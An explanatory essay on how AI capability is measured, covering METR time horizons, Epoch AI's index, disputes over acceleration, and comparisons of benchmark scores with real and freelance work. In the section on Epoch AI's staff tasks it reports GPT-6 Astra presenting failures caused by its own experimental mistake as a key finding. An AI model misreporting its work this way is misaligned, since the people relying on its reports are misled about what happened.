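Longer tasks reduce the saturation problem, but it is harder to measure how long they take people. Suppose the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, while the estimates for shorter tasks are right. If only the newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks, one doubling in the trend comes from this error. At the reported rate, horizons double 3.3 times in a year. Removing the false doubling would lengthen the doubling time for that year to 5.1 months.

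### Putting benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark has been both easy enough for the models of 2022 and hard enough for those of 2026. One solution is to join several benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI does this in the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), using a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation:

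score of model m on benchmark b = logistic(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but it is useful only over a narrow range of ability.

The ECI's method resembles the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data, except that it treats a whole benchmark as one exam question. It also has no equivalent to the time humans take on a task. Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets Epoch AI combine many kinds of benchmark but makes the index harder to interpret.

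Suppose four models have taken an easy benchmark, a hard one or both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested |
| Q | 73% | 12% |
| R | 88% | 50% |
| S | Not tested | 88% |

P and S have no test in common, but Q and R connect them. The scores of 12%, 50%, 73% and 88% are about −2, 0, 1 and 2 in log-odds.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the evaluator can give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The abilities of P, Q and R are then 0, 1 and 2. From Q to R, ability rises by 1 and the log-odds on the hard benchmark rise by 2, so that benchmark's slope is 2. R scores 50% on it, so its difficulty equals R's ability, which is 2. S has log-odds of 2 on the same benchmark, which at a slope of 2 puts its ability one unit above the difficulty, at 3.

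The evaluator can check the result by testing its predictions that S will score about 95% on the easy benchmark and P about 2% on the hard one. With more models and benchmarks, no set of abilities, difficulties and slopes will fit every score perfectly, so a computer searches for the set that fits best overall.

Epoch AI's units are as arbitrary as those in the example. According to Lewis, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.7 in an early version of the index and has 150 now, because Epoch AI changed the scale. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

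### When the link is weak

If Q had not been run on the hard benchmark, R would be the only model with scores on both benchmarks. R's score would still fix the hard benchmark's difficulty at 2, but nothing would fix the slope. A slope of 1 would put S's ability at 4, a slope of 2 would put it at 3, and a slope of 4 would put it at 2.5. All three fit the scores perfectly. Epoch AI's fitting program includes a mild penalty that favours some parameter values over others, and in a case like this the penalty would determine the estimate. If no model had scores on both benchmarks, S could be anywhere on the scale.

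Two shared models can also be too few. If the hard benchmark has 50 tasks, Q solved 6 of them, but with different luck it could easily have solved 3 or 12. S's estimated ability would then be 2.7 or 3.7, even though S's own results hadn't changed. A shared model that scores near 0% or 100% on either benchmark contributes very little, because small errors in such a score produce large differences in log-odds.

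The real index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. The early data are especially sparse. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people had felt that the earlier improvement was larger. They suggested that sparse data might have made the estimates for early models unreliable.

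Anthropic built its internal version of the index by adding many of its own benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but so few results link the internal part to the public part that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Some analysts convert ECI scores into time horizons, which yields a figure for models too capable for METR's older tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with the horizons that two developers report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion may not explain the whole gap, because real research is messier than METR's tasks and might give shorter horizons even if the conversion were exact. Still, the relationship between ECI scores and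 time horizons, which held for past models on one kind of task, didn't predict the horizons these developers reported.

### What a single score leaves out

A common scale treats models as stronger or weaker overall, but many are better at some kinds of task than others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of especially hard mathematics problems. On a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, however, Astra only equals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although it costs less, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. An overall score raised by Astra's mathematics results could mislead a firm buying a coding agent.

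The mix of benchmarks can also change the ranking. Suppose one model has an ability of 4 in mathematics and 2 in software, while another has 3 in both. An index that weights the subjects equally gives both models a score of 3. If adding another software benchmark raises software's weight to two-thirds, the first model's score falls to 2.7 while the second's stays at 3, even though neither model has changed.

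FrontierMath Tier 4 is also nearly saturated. Astra's successor can gain at most two points on it, so further improvement in mathematics will hardly show unless someone adds harder problems. Evaluators should therefore publish a score for each subject beside the index and list the benchmarks used for each score.

### The dispute over equal units

Even with good links and a balanced mix, a scale may not support claims about acceleration. To say that progress has sped up, an analyst has to know that this year's gain was larger than last year's. That comparison requires units that represent the same amount everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has such units.

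The easy benchmark in the example shows the difficulty. Suppose P, Q and R came out a year apart:

| Scale | Gain from P to Q | Gain from Q to R | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of tasks solved | 23 points | 15 points | Slowing |
| Log-odds, as in the ECI | 1 | 1 | Steady |
| Odds of success (successes per failure) | 1.7 | 4.6 | Accelerating |

All three scales use the same results and rank the models in the same order. They differ only in how far apart they place the models.

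Lewis argues that this objection also applies to time horizons. Although hours are real units, an hour of human time needn't be a fixed amount of capability. By METR's estimates at the time, the horizon grew from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade was about a fifth of the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which seems far more plausible.

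Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. The horizons of leading models rose through that range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in horizons during those two years may therefore reflect tasks getting longer without getting much harder.

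### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the later part. A pair of straight lines best described the first three measures, with one line for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

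Lewis suspects that the benchmarks produced some of this speed-up. Designers build new tests to separate the latest models, and from 2024 many of the new tests required mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In his analysis, benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The ECI is supposed to correct for different slopes, but the correction works properly only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. If the scale shifted towards the skills that reasoning models are best at, their general ability would seem to improve faster than it did.

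METR's tasks could have a similar flaw. Roughly the shortest quarter come mostly from a separate set of very simple software actions, and most of the rest come from HCAST. Lewis argues that success on HCAST tasks may depend more sharply on ability, because each task requires many correct actions in a row. Steady improvement would then appear to speed up once models moved from the short set to HCAST. In that case, the ECI and the time horizon would not be independent evidence of a speed-up, because both would have switched to more sensitive tests at about the same time.

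Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most of the models in the data score near the maximum on them. He also concedes that the ECI's broad shape hardly depends on the assumed curve. A straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the data about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864.

The WeirdML result can be read either way. Lewis counts it as support for his view because WeirdML is a single benchmark whose mix of tasks didn't change. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and that recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect.

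Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up, since reasoning models also started from a higher level and the pattern held across several ways of choosing the data. The "two to three times" figure is much less certain because it depends on the units. Epoch AI adds that programs can check answers automatically in both subjects, which makes them easy to train models on, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

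A newer claim of acceleration has the same weaknesses. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public version relies largely on Anthropic's internal ECI. He adds that the released models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. A single jump and a steeper trend imply quite different futures, because only the steeper trend would make later progress faster.

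Some comparisons don't need equal units. If a closed model reached a score in March and an open model matched it in June, the open model is three months behind on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The date when a model first completes a particular task doesn't depend on units either. Acceleration does, so an evaluator who claims that progress is speeding up can plot the same results on at least two scales, such as the percentage of tasks solved and the log-odds, and say whether the speed-up appears on both.

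## Checking scores against real work

To check whether a score predicts performance on real work, an evaluator needs to give the same agents a sample of real jobs and have people who would have used the work judge it. The judges should also see human work, without knowing who did each piece, because they sometimes reject good human work too.

A benchmark can rank models correctly without predicting how often they will succeed at real work. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a coding benchmark, and a firm accepts 5%, 8%, 14%, 22% and 35% of their repairs. The benchmark puts the models in the right order, which is enough for an analyst who only needs a ranking. But a buyer who expected nine in ten of the best model's repairs to be right would greatly overestimate how many the firm would accept. Checks of benchmark scores against real work should also compare models of similar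 age. Newer models score higher on almost everything, so nearly any two tests will seem to agree if the comparison runs from GPT-4 to the latest release.

### What test tasks leave out

METR calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can usually score them. Five things are commonly missing:

| Missing from the test | Example from real work |
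|---|---|
| Prior context | A maintainer did one of METR's jobs in 20 minutes, and a skilled outsider took 113 |
| Unclear goals | A manager asks for "a better report" and leaves the writer to decide what better means |
| Other people | Colleagues answer questions, disagree and change their minds |
| Slow feedback | A research team may not know for months whether it chose a good direction |
| Quality that no test checks | A program gives the right output, but nobody else can follow its code |

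A benchmark designer can restore some features of real work, for instance by leaving a task's background in a folder of old emails. It is harder to restore slow feedback, which takes time, and aspects of quality that automated scoring misses, which need human judges.

### Human review of code that passes

METR's 2025 research update compared automatic tests with human review on 18 jobs from two open-source projects. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests on 38% of the jobs. When METR staff reviewed its code, they found none that the projects could have used as it stood. Code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole job.

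An agent can save a developer time even if all its passing code needs repair, though the percentage of time saved will be lower than its pass rate. Suppose a job takes a developer 75 minutes, and the agent's code passes 38% of the time and then needs 25 minutes of repair. If the developer does the jobs it fails from scratch, the average time per job falls to 56 minutes, a saving of about a quarter. Writing the instructions and reading the failed attempts would use up some of that.

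METR later asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would accept code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To avoid counting the maintainers' inconsistency against the agents, METR treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scores 50%. Even with that correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

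The agents had one attempt each and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so "about half" isn't an estimate for current ones. The study does show that those models often passed the tests with work a maintainer wouldn't accept, on a benchmark that many people treat as a measure of practical skill.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

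In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

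The AI models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style and asked to make a graphic in that style, but it put so much into the chart that its point was unclear. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

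Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Another reason is that an agent can meet most criteria but rarely complete a whole task. If a task has ten criteria and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 90% per criterion, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows how an agent can improve for a long time while completing very few tasks and then start completing many.

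Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates that work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it also hides progress, because the average score then covers only tasks that models still can't do.

Epoch AI ran a second trial in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. Leading the index therefore doesn't indicate that a model can take over these jobs. The trial used few tasks, all from one research organisation, so it can't show how large the gap is elsewhere. Human first drafts also get revised, so it would help to score employees' unrevised drafts on the same criteria.

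### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) covers more kinds of work. It tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good.

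The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Almost half of the failures in that first round were poor-quality work, and over a third were incomplete. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from 6 successes to 99. The later score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so chance can't explain the increase. Stronger scaffolds may explain part of it, because the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, paired newer models with them in a round earlier in 2026.

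Human-level performance on this index is a score somewhere above 50%, not 100%. If a second professional of equal skill redid every project, judges would prefer the new version about as often as the old one, and ties count as successes. Fable 5.2 may therefore be closer to a typical freelancer than its score of 41.3% suggests, although its failures could also be much worse than a professional's.

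Judging this work takes care. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D design that the picture was supposed to depict was crude and misshapen. The Center also built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work in the proper software and inspects them as a client would. It calibrated the judge on earlier models' work but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

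Fable 5.2 matched or beat a paid professional on two in five projects but didn't meet Epoch AI's standard. These results don't conflict, because freelance clients write briefs for strangers and include much of the context, while employees are expected to know how their organisation works. The index also counts each success separately, whereas Epoch AI wants to know whether it can stop checking a whole category of work.

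### Tasks that need judgement

METR added tasks involving judgement to its tests in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In the same account, METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If the bar means competent work, this is compatible with the finding that no design was useful, since a researcher can find a proposal competent and still have no reason to carry it out. A buyer would care about usefulness, while someone tracking progress would learn more from the change in level.

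In an earlier evaluation by METR (2026), in June, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. But its judgement failed on a more open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. An agent that picks the wrong measure can do every later step well and still produce a useless result. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they supply the measure.

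Scores on such tasks depend on a few experts' opinions, and experts can disagree about what counts as good work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An evaluator can at least check whether the judges' standards have changed by mixing some old submissions, unlabelled, into each new batch and comparing their new scores with the original ones.

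### The dispute over internal task lengths

AI companies themselves have reported the largest gap between tests and practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varies by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, but a 75% failure rate for complex code that runs finished models.

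Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' internal horizons. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also compares the internal horizons with the 26.7 hours extrapolated for the best model available on 1 September. This gives ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison, because the larger ones also include the difference between the models the companies measured and the best one available.

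A 12-minute horizon is compatible with finishing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If both figures describe the same agents, a logistic curve through them has a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's on METR's tasks, and reaches 50% success at about two hours. Reports of an internal horizon therefore need to include the success rate, since the same agent can have a horizon of 12 minutes at one rate and two hours at another.

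The ratio of 33 measures exaggeration only if the two horizons measure the same thing, and they differ in at least three ways.

METR's designers remove tasks that turn out to be impossible or unclear, but staff at a company delegate whatever they need done, and some of it may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic success curve with a slope of 0.41 per doubling of task length, those impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon about tenfold but the 50% horizon less than twofold. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Staff may also keep back jobs they expect an agent to fail, which can raise its measured success rate.

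A program grades most of METR's tasks, but an employee who delegates a job wants a result they can use. In METR's 2025 review, judging an agent's work by whether it was usable was alone enough to lower its success rate from 38% to zero. If OpenAI and Google count only usable work, the time horizons they measure should be shorter than METR's, even on identical tasks.

METR measures how long tasks take capable newcomers. The Rundown AI describes OpenAI's hours as the time its researchers would take, and researchers know their own projects. In METR's example, the outsider took more than five times as long as the maintainer. If that were typical, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as over an hour on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 6. One example can't establish a conversion rate, but adjusting for familiarity would clearly lower the ratio.

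The benchmark figure in the ratio, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes), is also partly guesswork. With a slope like Opus 4.5's, it implies a 50% horizon of about 70 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's older tasks could measure reliably.

Together these differences could explain the whole gap, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. So the ratio doesn't show that benchmarks overstate ability on comparable tasks by a factor of 33. But Naam is right that a manager who reads an extrapolated horizon as the length of job that staff can safely delegate will be wrong by a wide margin.

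His evidence on growth is harder to answer. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. A fixed difference in context or grading would shorten the June and October horizons by the same factor, so it would not affect the growth rate. But a change in the tasks could slow the measured growth. As agents improve, staff probably give them vaguer and harder tasks, which lowers the success rate at each length. OpenAI could test this by saving the tasks from June and giving them to October's agents.

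Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing comparable, so outsiders can't check whether its models do better on internal work. METR did get access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

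### Do benchmarks exaggerate or lag?

Benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do, partly because of the tasks they include. Naam argues that tests favour cut-and-dried tasks because a program has to be able to grade them. Developers also train models by rewarding success that a program can check, so models improve most on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches to the exam. In the direct checks, scores fell when maintainers judged code and when Epoch AI's staff judged the kind of work they do themselves, which supports the argument.

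Others worry that tests lag behind what models can do, as Cotra found with METR's nearly saturated tasks. In June 2026, METR couldn't establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement.

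Tests also usually make the agent work alone, while a skilled user can divide up the job, notice mistakes early and bring in a better tool. The token-budget mistake that spoiled GPT-6 Astra's experiment at Epoch AI would have taken a supervising researcher perhaps a minute to correct. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, and the median respondent reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but an agent that fails when left alone can still be useful to someone who checks its work.

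Both cases can be right because they concern different uses. Benchmarks tend to exaggerate how much ordinary work an agent can finish unsupervised, which matters most to a buyer hoping to remove supervision. They can also understate what experts achieve with the same model, a good scaffold and a large budget, and safety officials have to worry about such experts.

A firm can measure the second kind of use with a randomised trial. Staff forecast how long each job will take, the firm tosses a coin to decide whether they may use the agent, and it then records all the time they spend, including on checking and repairing the agent's work. If four-fifths of jobs take between a third of and three times the forecast time, the firm needs about 140 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in time. The firm should choose jobs that staff would have done anyway, and choose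 them before anyone knows which ones staff may use the agent for.
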